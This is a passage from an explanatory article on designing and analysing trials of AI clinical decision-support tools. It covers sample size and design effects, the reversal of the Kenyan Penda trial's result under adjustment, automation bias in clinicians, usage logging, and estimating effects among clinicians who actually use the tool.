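| Divided by 0.9 for losses | 7,700 | 58,000 |

The trial's target was 9,000 patients, or 100 officers with about 90 each. A more cautious version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives about 8,400. The planners may have used that figure and rounded up, or may have added a margin.

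The smaller improvement needs 7.5 times as many patients, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference. It is also more realistic, because clinicians can't prevent every treatment failure, and halving them is a lot to expect from advice that officers are free to ignore. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better by themselves. Better decisions may therefore change few outcomes.

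### What a design effect of 1.5 assumes

With 90 patients per officer (m = 90), the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, is 1.5 if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is about 0.006 (0.5 / 89).

That looks negligible, but for a rare outcome it describes quite large differences between clinicians. The standard deviation of clinicians' true failure rates is:

√(ICC × p × (1 − p))

With an average failure rate of 2%, this is about 1 percentage point, so some officers would have a true rate near zero and others near 4%. The next table shows how the number of patients needed grows if officers differ more than that, assuming 90 patients per officer and the original target of 1%.

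| Standard deviation of true failure rates | ICC | Design effect | Patients needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5,100 |
| 1.0 point | 0.0056 | 1.5 | 7,700 |
| 1.4 points | 0.01 | 1.9 | 9,700 |
| 2.0 points | 0.02 | 2.8 | 14,300 |
| 3.1 points | 0.05 | 5.5 | 28,000 |

A wrong guess about the ICC can therefore leave a trial badly short of patients. A methodology guide, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, gives typical ICCs of 0.01 to 0.10 for educational programmes delivered to whole clinical sites. But the ICC depends on how common the outcome is, so a range for other outcomes is a poor guide to the ICC for treatment failure. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, suggest estimating the ICC from a similar trial or from routine records. They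 also warn that for yes-or-no outcomes the formula needs an ICC on the scale of proportions, but logistic models report one on a different scale.

In Kenya, the guessed design effect of 1.4 seems to have been about right. The confidence interval for the main result is roughly as wide as that value would produce, although the adjustment for clinics also affects the width.

Clinicians with unequal caseloads push the design effect up again. If the number of patients per clinician has a standard deviation equal to a fraction v of its mean, the usual approximation is:

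Design effect = 1 + [m × (1 + v²) − 1] × ICC

For v = 0.6, the Kenyan design effect rises from 1.5 to 1.7 and the trial needs about 8,700 patients. Lauer, Kleinman and Reich (2015), in *The Effect of Cluster Size Variability on Statistical Power in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, note that few studies allow for variation in cluster size. Hemming and Taljaard's rule of thumb is to add 25% more clusters. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* reports that whole clusters sometimes drop out or never start, so recruiting a few spare ones is also sensible.

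### When more patients cannot help

The figure of 58,000 holds only if the trial recruits more clinicians as it grows, so that each still has about 90 patients with complete follow-up. That would take about 580 officers. If the same 103 officers treated all 58,000 patients, each would have over 500 and the design effect would be nearly 4. The chance of detecting a fall to 1.6% would be about 42% instead of 80%.

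Even unlimited patients would not rescue that trial. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, show that a fixed number of clusters puts a ceiling on power. The smallest workable number per arm is:

Clusters per arm > independent patients per arm × ICC

For a fall to 1.6%, this is 17,300 × 0.0056, or about 97 officers per arm. The trial had 51 or 52 per arm, so its power would level off at about 53%.

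| Officers in total | Patients each | Patients followed up in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 103 | No number is enough | |
| 200 | 6,650 | 1.3 million |
| 300 | 330 | 98,000 |
| 400 | 170 | 67,000 |
| 580 | 90 | 52,000 |

Evaluators should calculate the minimum number of units per arm first, because it takes one multiplication and can rule out a design immediately. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units* describes a trial that needed 139 independent patients per arm. With an assumed ICC of 0.03, the trial needed at least 5 units per arm (139 × 0.03 = 4.17, rounded up). The planners chose 8 so that each unit needed only about 50 patients.

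If there are no more clinicians to recruit, a baseline period can raise power, because it shows which clinicians had high failure rates before anyone got the tool. A crossover design raises power further if carry-over is unlikely.

### A result that changes direction

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). Those counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, or slightly more failures with the tool. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), or fewer failures with the tool. They estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more.

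The news coverage could have left readers with either impression. The University of Birmingham's statement gives 2.2% against 2.0%, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both say the difference was not statistically significant, but neither mentions that its direction depends on the adjustment.

The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.5, and the adjusted interval excludes an effect that large. A smaller benefit or a little harm remains possible. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to a lower event rate than they expected, but this doesn't fit their plan, which assumed 2% in the control arm. The main problem is that they planned for a very large effect. The adjusted estimate is close to a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, which would take 58,000 patients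 to detect by the calculation above. For serious outcomes such as hospitalisation or death, they estimated from simulations that a trial would need more than 100,000.

### How the adjustment works

Agweyu and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which in its simplest form is:

Log odds of failure = a + b × tool + clinic effect + clinician effect

"Tool" is 1 for assisted patients and 0 for others, and b is the logarithm of the adjusted odds ratio (here ln 0.77, or −0.26). The clinic and clinician effects are random intercepts, so each clinic and clinician has its own baseline failure rate. The model treats these baselines as normally distributed, estimates their spread, and shrinks the baseline of a clinician with few patients towards the average.

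The clinician intercepts account for the clustering of patients by clinician. The clinic intercepts make the model rely mainly on comparisons between tool-arm and control-arm patients at the same clinic, which matters because the arms were spread unevenly across clinics. Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool arm and 401 in the control arm, Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24.

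In the table below, the patient numbers and the bottom row are real. The split of failures between the two groups of clinics is invented to show how the reversal could happen.

| Clinics | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight with more patients in the tool arm | 52 of 1,511 (3.4%) | 87 of 3,291 (2.6%) |
| Eight with more patients in the control arm | 42 of 3,143 (1.3%) | 15 of 1,402 (1.1%) |
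| All sixteen | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |

In this example, the tool reduces failures in both groups of clinics, and the combined odds ratio within the groups is 0.77. The overall failure rate is still higher with the tool because 70% of assisted patients came from the clinics with more failures, compared with 32% of unaided patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If this is what happened, the adjusted figure is better, because the tool did not influence which clinic a patient visited.

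The clinician intercepts could also have produced some of the reversal, which would be more worrying. Suppose one busy officer with the tool saw 400 patients and 20 of them had treatment failures. Without that officer, the tool arm's failure rate would be 1.9%, below the control arm's. The officer's intercept would absorb much of the excess, making the tool's estimated effect look better. But the officer might have had an ordinary failure rate before the tool arrived and become worse with it. Because each officer worked in only one arm, the trial data can't be used to separate a high baseline from a harmful effect of the tool. If busy clinicians do worse with the tool, an estimate that gives them less weight than their share of patients will make the tool look better for patients than it is.

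Failure counts for each clinic and officer would do much to settle this. Agweyu and colleagues plan to deposit the trial's outcome data publicly within a year of publication. A simple first check would be to compare the arms within each clinic and combine the 16 results.

Adjusting further for patient and clinician characteristics moved the odds ratio to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). According to the notes to the results, these characteristics included the diagnosis. Adjusting for diagnosis is questionable because the tool gives diagnostic advice and may have changed the diagnosis the officer recorded.

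Better randomisation could have avoided most of this problem. The paper describes randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight but does not mention randomising separately within each clinic. With about six officers per clinic, uneven splits between trial arms are likely by chance. Hemming and Taljaard recommend balancing cluster trials on features such as location, size and earlier results, and adjusting for those features in the analysis.

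### Letting the effect differ between clinics

In the basic model, the tool changes the odds of failure by the same factor in every clinic. Adding a random treatment slope gives each clinic its own effect, equal to b plus a deviation. The standard deviation of those deviations, τ, measures how much the effect varies between clinics.

Agweyu and colleagues fitted such a model and estimated a pooled odds ratio of 0.76 (0.50 to 1.12). This interval is wider than the main one because the average now also depends on which 16 clinics happened to take part. They estimated τ at 0.22 on the log-odds scale (0.01 to 0.67) and describe the variation between sites as low.

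That description is too confident, because the data are compatible both with a tool that works almost identically everywhere and with one that does harm at many clinics. If the true average is 0.76, a τ of 0.22 would put 95% of clinics between 0.49 and 1.17, and the tool would increase failures at about 11% of all clinics. With a τ of 0.67, it would increase failures at about a third.

The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the model therefore pulls each clinic's estimate strongly towards the pooled one. Kawangware's 24 unaided patients would be expected to produce only half a failure in total, so its estimate must come almost entirely from the other clinics.

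These slopes also describe clinics, each of which had officers in both arms. They don't show how the effect differed between officers.

### Why few clusters make intervals too narrow

A mixed-effects model estimates how much clusters differ, and this estimate is poor when there are few clusters. The usual 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which is only right if the spread between clusters is known almost exactly. A t-distribution allows for the uncertainty by using a larger multiplier. In a two-arm trial, if the degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus two, the multiplier is 2.78 for 6 clusters, 2.14 for 16 and 1.98 for 103.

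Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect. A correct analysis should give a significant result in 5% of such trials. With 6 clusters, uncorrected mixed-effects models gave significant results in about 8.5% of trials, and generalised estimating equations, another common method, in 18.5%. Rates were still slightly off even with 70 clusters. Corrected methods stayed close to 5% throughout.

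Kahan and colleagues also reanalysed a real trial of blood transfusion policies that had six clusters. Every method estimated that the stricter policy saved 0.7 units of blood per patient, but the intervals differed. The uncorrected mixed model gave an interval of 0.2 to 1.2 units saved (p = 0.01), and the corrected one gave 0.0 to 1.4 (p = 0.04). A simple analysis of the six cluster averages gave an interval from 0.3 extra units used to 1.6 saved (p = 0.12). They judged 64 of 99 published cluster trials to be at risk of overstating their evidence, either by using an uncorrected model or by ignoring clustering altogether.

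The correction starts to matter less at about 40 clusters. The Kenyan trial had 103 officers, well above that number, but only 16 clinics, so conclusions about differences between clinics need more caution than the main result. Hospitals running their own trials with four or six wards should plan for a correction from the start and ask a statistician which one to use. *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model* (Li and Redden, 2015) compares five ways of counting the degrees of freedom for yes-or-no outcomes, where small and unequal clusters make the choice harder.

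### When patients see more than one clinician

The sample-size formula and the model both assume that each patient sees only one clinician. At the Kenyan clinics, shifts changed, patients asked for someone else, and officers reviewed each other's patients. Patients saw more than one officer in 560 visits. The officers came from both arms in 306 of these visits (55%) and from the same arm in the other 254, close to the even split that random pairing would produce.

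The paper gives three accounts of what the researchers did with these visits.

| Part of the paper | Account of the exclusions |
| --- | --- |
| Flow diagram | Removes 889 visits before counting the arms: 306 with officers from both arms, 570 with officers who had not consented, and 13 with no matching record. Then removes the 254 with several officers from one arm |
| Section on deviations | Describes the 306 only as visits with more than one officer, and reports that 254 of the deviations were left out of the main analysis because the patient's exposure or arm was in doubt |
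| Methods | Keeps visits managed by an officer from the wrong arm in the main analysis, and removes them only from a secondary, per-protocol one |

The flow diagram is probably the accurate one, because its numbers add up to the 9,347 patients in the main analysis. The per-protocol analysis has only 33 fewer patients, all from the control arm, so it can't have dropped hundreds of mixed visits that the main analysis included. The reason given for removing the 254 also doesn't fit the flow diagram, since a patient who saw two officers from the same arm was in that arm.

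Excluding these 560 patients could affect the result. If treatment failed for the usual 2% of them, the exclusions removed about 12 failures. If it failed for 10%, they removed 56, compared with the 196 in the whole analysis. A higher rate is plausible, because the paper lists follow-up reviews as one reason for seeing a second officer. Some of those patients may have come back because they were still ill, which is part of the definition of treatment failure. A red alert might also lead an officer to call in a colleague, and excluding those visits would then remove different kinds of patients from the two arms.

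A safer rule is to assign every patient to the arm of the first clinician they see and keep them there for the main analysis. This preserves the randomisation, though it dilutes the measured effect when the second clinician comes from the other arm. Researchers can still report separately on patients who saw only one clinician.

Other departures were smaller. A configuration error in the record system gave some control officers access to the tool and accounted for 45 violations, but exposure of about 1% of the control patients would hardly change the estimate. Conversation between officers at the same clinic is harder to measure and might have made the arms more alike. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool arm and 29 in the control arm. Those losses are far below the planned 10%, but the difference of 32 patients is larger than the difference of 8 failures between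 the arms.

### Better notes and half-followed alerts

The tool did improve the officers' notes. A panel of six family physicians assessed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The lower limits of all three intervals were above 1.2. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, had also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

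Trials can detect improvements like these with far fewer patients because the outcome is common. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of good treatment plans takes about 700 patients before any allowance for clustering, compared with 4,600 to detect a halving of treatment failure. But such a measure is risky as the main outcome because the officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so a better note may partly reflect text copied from the tool. More direct measures of care showed no clear improvement.

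| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five | 36% | 38% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Patient classed as at risk of diabetes | 54% | 50% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

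Some of these groups were small, and the diabetes result could easily be chance because the researchers tested many outcomes. Patients were equally satisfied in both arms, and the median visit took 11 minutes in each. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but this was an unplanned analysis.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice justified in 284 cases. It therefore did not consider the decision justified in at least 521 of the 805 cases where officers followed only part of the advice or none of it.

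Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told NPR that its advice is helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Some of the partial adherence may therefore have been reasonable. For instance, a patient might have been unable to afford a test, and the panel, which read the records afterwards, might not have known that.

Low adherence greatly increases the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose the tool would halve treatment failures if officers always acted on its advice, but only 40% of patients get that benefit. Failures then fall by 20%, from 2.0% to 1.6%, and the trial needs 58,000 patients instead of 7,700. A short pilot that counts how often clinicians act on the advice would give planners a much more realistic target.

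## Recording who uses the tool and how

When a trial finds no benefit, the tool may have given bad advice, or clinicians may have ignored good advice or never seen it. These problems need different remedies, and a hospital can tell them apart only if it has logged what each clinician saw and did.

Penda Health introduced AI Consult at its Nairobi clinics in early 2025, before the randomised trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an infant seen during this period with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, who died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the system did not yet track acknowledgements or reliably show red alerts on the screen.

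### What to log

A usage log extends the handover records described earlier. It has one entry per clinician for each case. The table gives invented entries for a case in which a nurse receives a sepsis alert and phones a physician.

| Item | Nurse | Physician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output shown | 14:02 | 14:02 |
| Output opened | 14:05 | Never, but heard of it by phone at 14:10 |
| Judgment before | Sepsis unlikely | None, had not seen the patient |
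| Judgment after | Sepsis possible | Sepsis unlikely |
| Agreement with the tool | Yes | No |
| Override and reason | None | Recent surgery explains the fever |
| Time taken | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

A log that counts only the physician's clicks would class a decision as unaided even when an alert prompted the phone call that led to it. The log should also include cases the tool did not flag.

The times matter because clinicians may open an output too late to use it. Penda first ran its tool when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Penda then moved the check to the moment the clinician finished a section of the record, but some clinicians still typed their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

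A short list of reasons for overriding the tool should separate disbelief in its result from practical obstacles, such as a test the patient can't afford. EAGLE took a simple step toward this by sending follow-up emails to clinicians who gave no reason. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* recommends writing one line about every disagreement, because after a year the lines show where the tool fails in that department.

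The clinician's judgment before seeing the tool's output is the most useful entry, but it takes the most work to collect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests that a safer workflow may need it for every reading. A busy hospital could instead collect it for a random sample of cases, which would be enough to estimate how the tool changes decisions.

It also helps to run the tool silently for clinicians who don't have it, which Penda called shadow mode. The tool analysed the comparison group's visits and stored its alerts without showing them, so Korom and colleagues could count how often unassisted clinicians did something the tool would have flagged.

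Voluntary ratings are a poor substitute for recording who uses the tool and how. Penda's clinicians rated only 12.5% of 155,450 outputs, and 94.5% of their ratings were positive. Yet at the start of the study, they left serious alerts unresolved in more than a third of visits.

### Uptake and reliance

Uptake is the share of eligible cases in which a clinician opened the tool's output. Suppose a clinician had the tool for 1,000 cases and opened its output in 600, an uptake of 60%. In 400 of those 600, the output matched the clinician's first judgment. In the other 200 the two differed, so for a yes-or-no decision exactly one of them was right in each case.

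| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician switched to the tool's answer | 72 | 16 |
| Clinician kept the first answer | 48 | 64 |

- Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Its rate is 16 / 80, or 20%.
- Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Its rate is 48 / 120, or 40%.
- Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Its rate is (72 + 64) / 200, or 68%.

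By switching, the clinician corrected 72 errors and made 16 new ones, a net gain of 56 correct decisions.

Simpler measures can be misleading. The clinician's final answer matched the tool's in 488 of the 600 cases (81%), but this overstates dependence on the tool because the clinician had already reached the same answer in 400 of them. The acceptance rate, 88 of 200 disagreements, is also a poor measure of how well the clinician chose which suggestions to accept. A colleague who accepted the same number at random would take about 53 correct suggestions and 35 wrong ones, for a net gain of only 18.

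Over-reliance is hard to measure in ordinary practice because wrong advice is uncommon. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a clinician would need to see at least 1,600 outputs to encounter 80 wrong ones. Even then, the 95% interval around an over-reliance rate of 20% would run from about 13% to 30%. Researchers therefore usually study automation bias by choosing cases on which the tool is wrong or by planting errors.

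### What happens when the tool is wrong

In the mammogram experiment described earlier, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed when using the AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, also tracked where the readers looked. The ten NHS readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, judged the mammograms unaided and then with the AI six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked suspicious areas in 14 healthy women.

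The median reader cleared 3 of those healthy women without the AI and 5 or 6 with it, even though its marks were wrong.

Automation bias doesn't predict that improvement. Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower their score on cancers and raise it on healthy women. Since the AI round always came second, the design can't rule this out. Recalls fell by 32 percentage points among the missed cancers and by 18 among the healthy women, so a general shift could account for much of the drop in sensitivity. Results for the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help test this, because a general shift should have reduced recalls there too.

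The eye movements offer some support for automation bias, though the changes were small. On the missed cancers, readers fixated 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, or about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading. Hall quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. The readers were new to working with AI, and more practice could make them either more sceptical or more complacent.

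Reading time is easier to collect than eye movements because most hospital systems can already record it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The two groups contain different images, so the difference does not prove that readers hurried. A hospital could compare reading times for unflagged images before and after adoption and look more closely at any reader whose times fall sharply.

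*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of order. The trial recruited physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free advice, while the other got advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

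This is good evidence that training does not make physicians immune to bad advice. It doesn't show that the physicians did worse than they would have alone, because no group worked without ChatGPT. The difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Persuasive explanations can reduce under-reliance but worsen over-reliance. In a 2026 chest imaging study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better explanations led readers to reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more incorrect ones. A hospital that tracked only how often readers accepted suggestions would see acceptance rise in both cases and might count the whole increase as success.

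*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated screening with Australian data and found that automation bias improved results when one person read each image but worsened them when several did. This may be because deferring to a good tool helps a weaker reader but makes members of a team more likely to miss the same cancers.

### How responsibility changes revisions

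Clinicians may also respond differently to advice depending on who will be held responsible for a mistake. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) randomised 105 Chinese physicians to four versions of an online task and analysed 96, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, rated their confidence, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

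A control group got no statement about responsibility. Other physicians read either that they bore full responsibility or that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. Physicians in the "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in points | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
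| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy before they saw the AI's answer. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups then revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the others. Yet one of these two groups finished with the lowest accuracy and the other with the highest. A log therefore needs to show whether revisions were right as well as how many there were.

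The size of the benefit is doubtful because each group had only 24 physicians, and they faced no real liability. A reminder that appears during a disagreement may also help by making people stop and check, regardless of its message about responsibility. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. They also describe simple randomisation, which would split 96 people into four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 attempts, so their account of the allocation is probably incomplete.

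A hospital should keep a dated record of its policy on responsibility and of the wording on the screen. If either changes during a study, clinicians may revise their decisions differently even though the tool is the same.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

The Penda study shows how these measures work in live care. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, who together handled 39,579 visits. (The paper's abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups' visits add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

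In February, clinicians had the tool and some training. In March, Penda added active support. Colleagues at each clinic coached users, managers followed up with clinicians who ignored alerts, and each clinician saw how they ranked against their peers.

| Type of error | Relative reduction in February | Relative reduction with active support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
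| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

With active support, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These gains are substantial, but the reviewers saw only the notes, and assisted clinicians wrote longer ones (about 600 characters by the end, versus 490), so some of the improvement may be in documentation. The share of patients who said they did not feel better was similar with the tool (3.8%) and without it (4.3%). OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

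Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool had a significantly greater effect with active support. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the tool reduced errors. Comparing the two periods using the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.04 for history-taking, 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis, and the effect on tests shrank slightly. Penda also sped up the tool and fixed faults in it during the first month, and its clinicians gained practice, so the increase can't be attributed to coaching alone. To isolate the effect of support, Penda would have had to randomise the support as well.

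The alert records show a clearer change. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the tool's last check in any category was still red. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were left in red, which suggests that clinicians with the tool were mostly not acting on its alerts. The rate later fell to 20% in the assisted group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

Clinicians varied widely in how they responded to alerts. The rate of unresolved alerts fell from 20% to zero at the 10th percentile, among the most responsive clinicians, and fell considerably at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. At the 90th percentile, among the least responsive, it rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged. Some of the spread is due to chance, because a typical clinician had about 35 visits a week in the study, and a weekly rate of 20% would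 have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points.

A high left-in-red rate does not necessarily mean under-reliance. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits whose diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% of those left in green. The alerts were therefore informative, but the reviewers saw no diagnostic error in more than half of the red visits. For the choice of tests, error rates were similar across colours. Pushing every clinician towards a left-in-red rate of zero would press some of them to follow advice they had good reason to reject, or to edit their notes until the alert went away.

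Using alert records to select a subgroup of visits can also produce misleading results. Among visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 31.5%, twice the overall figure. But the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among assisted clinicians, perhaps because they had learned from earlier alerts. Their remaining visits with red alerts may therefore have differed from those of unassisted clinicians. Analyzing all visits avoids this problem.

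Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The difference was largest in visits where the tool ran many checks. The later randomised trial found no such difference.

### Two trials with uneven uptake

In the TRICORDER trial, uptake was so low that the result depends almost entirely on whom the researchers compared. The trial tested an AI stethoscope for detecting heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that 96 UK general practices with 701,933 patients got the device and 109 practices with 851,242 patients did not. The protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let clinicians use the device at their discretion.

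Clinicians rarely used the AI stethoscope. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports nearly 13,000 examinations in 12 months, or fewer than 2 for every 100 registered patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that after 12 months 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. The researchers blamed the extra steps and poor links with the practices' record systems. False alarms may also have discouraged use, since two thirds of the patients whom the device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

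The rate of new heart failure diagnoses did not differ significantly between the assigned groups, with a ratio of 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02). But when the researchers compared examined patients with similar patients in the control practices, the ratio was 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) for heart failure, 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) for atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heart rhythm), and 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) for valve disease.

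StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, points out that the news reports in August 2025 covered only the more favourable comparison, although the trial had already finished. That comparison included only half of the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the records of the rest. It also lost the protection of randomisation. In a comment on the post, Florian Klinglmueller adds that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease, so doctors would probably have found more heart disease among them anyway.

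In the EAGLE trial, the tool worked on average, but uptake varied among clinicians. *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) studied 165 clinicians in the arm with the tool. It defined adoption as ordering a heart scan after an alert, and classed 41 clinicians as high adopters and 124 as low adopters. Among patients with a positive AI result, high adopters diagnosed low ejection fraction in 33.9% and low adopters in 16.9%.

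This comparison is partly circular. The diagnosis requires a heart scan, so clinicians who order more scans will usually make more diagnoses. The published odds ratio is 1.62 (1.21 to 2.17), while the raw percentages give about 2.5, so adjustment seems to have removed some of the difference.

High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, and they tended to have less complex patients. Mayo Clinic, which holds a patent on the tool, reports that age, gender, years of experience and number of patients did not predict adoption. Across the trial, 19.5% of assisted patients with a positive result got the diagnosis. This implies that the high adopters, a quarter of the clinicians, saw only about 15% of those patients. With so few flagged patients each, some clinicians may have been classed as high adopters by chance, since a clinician who received two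 alerts and ordered two scans would have an adoption rate of 100%.

The definition of adoption would also fail in some other hospitals. In the Taiwanese trial by Tsai and colleagues, alerts mainly led doctors to consult a cardiologist. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that this made the scans more productive without increasing imaging overall. A log of only extra scans would have missed most of that response.

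### The effect among those who use the tool

Clinicians who use a tool may differ from those who don't, and the patients they use it on may differ from their other patients. If careful clinicians use it more, the tool will look better than it is. If clinicians mainly use it for difficult cases, it may look harmful even when it helps.

In a hypothetical trial, each arm had 1,000 patients with the disease. Clinicians in the assisted arm opened the tool for 500 of their 1,000.

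| | Patients with disease | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool available and opened | 500 | 425 (85%) |
| Tool available but not opened | 500 | 325 (65%) |
| Whole assisted arm | 1,000 | 750 (75%) |
| Whole comparison arm | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

Comparing users with non-users suggests a gain of 20 percentage points, and comparing users with the whole comparison arm suggests a gain of 15. Neither comparison is fair, because the clinicians chose when to open the tool.

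Analysis by assigned group compares everyone in each arm, whether or not they used the tool, and gives a gain of 5 points. This estimates the effect of adopting the tool, because some clinicians at a hospital that buys it won't open it. The estimate applies to hospitals with similar uptake, and a hospital that expects much lower uptake should expect a smaller gain.

Researchers can also estimate the effect among patients whose clinicians complied, meaning that they used the tool when they had it and would not have used it otherwise. Randomisation should put the same mix of patients in both arms, so about 500 patients in the comparison arm had clinicians who would have left the tool unopened. If an unopened tool changes nothing, clinicians caught 65% of those patients too, or 325. That leaves 375 caught among the other 500, or 75%. The effect among compliers is therefore 85 − 75 = 10 points.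 The general formula is:

Effect among compliers = effect by assigned group / (uptake in the assisted arm − uptake in the comparison arm)

In this example, the result is 5 / (0.5 − 0), or 10 points. The other 10 points of the 20-point gap between users and non-users existed before anyone opened the tool.

The estimated effect among compliers is no stronger as evidence than the 5-point effect, because the estimate and its uncertainty both double. If patients were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1 to 9 points for the 5-point effect and about 2 to 18 points for the effect among compliers.

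It also requires several assumptions beyond randomisation:

- Having the tool must affect patients only through its use. If clinicians learned from it and caught 2 points more of the patients for whom they left it unopened, the true effect among compliers would be 8 points, not 10.
- No clinician may do the reverse of the assignment, using the tool only when assigned to work without it.
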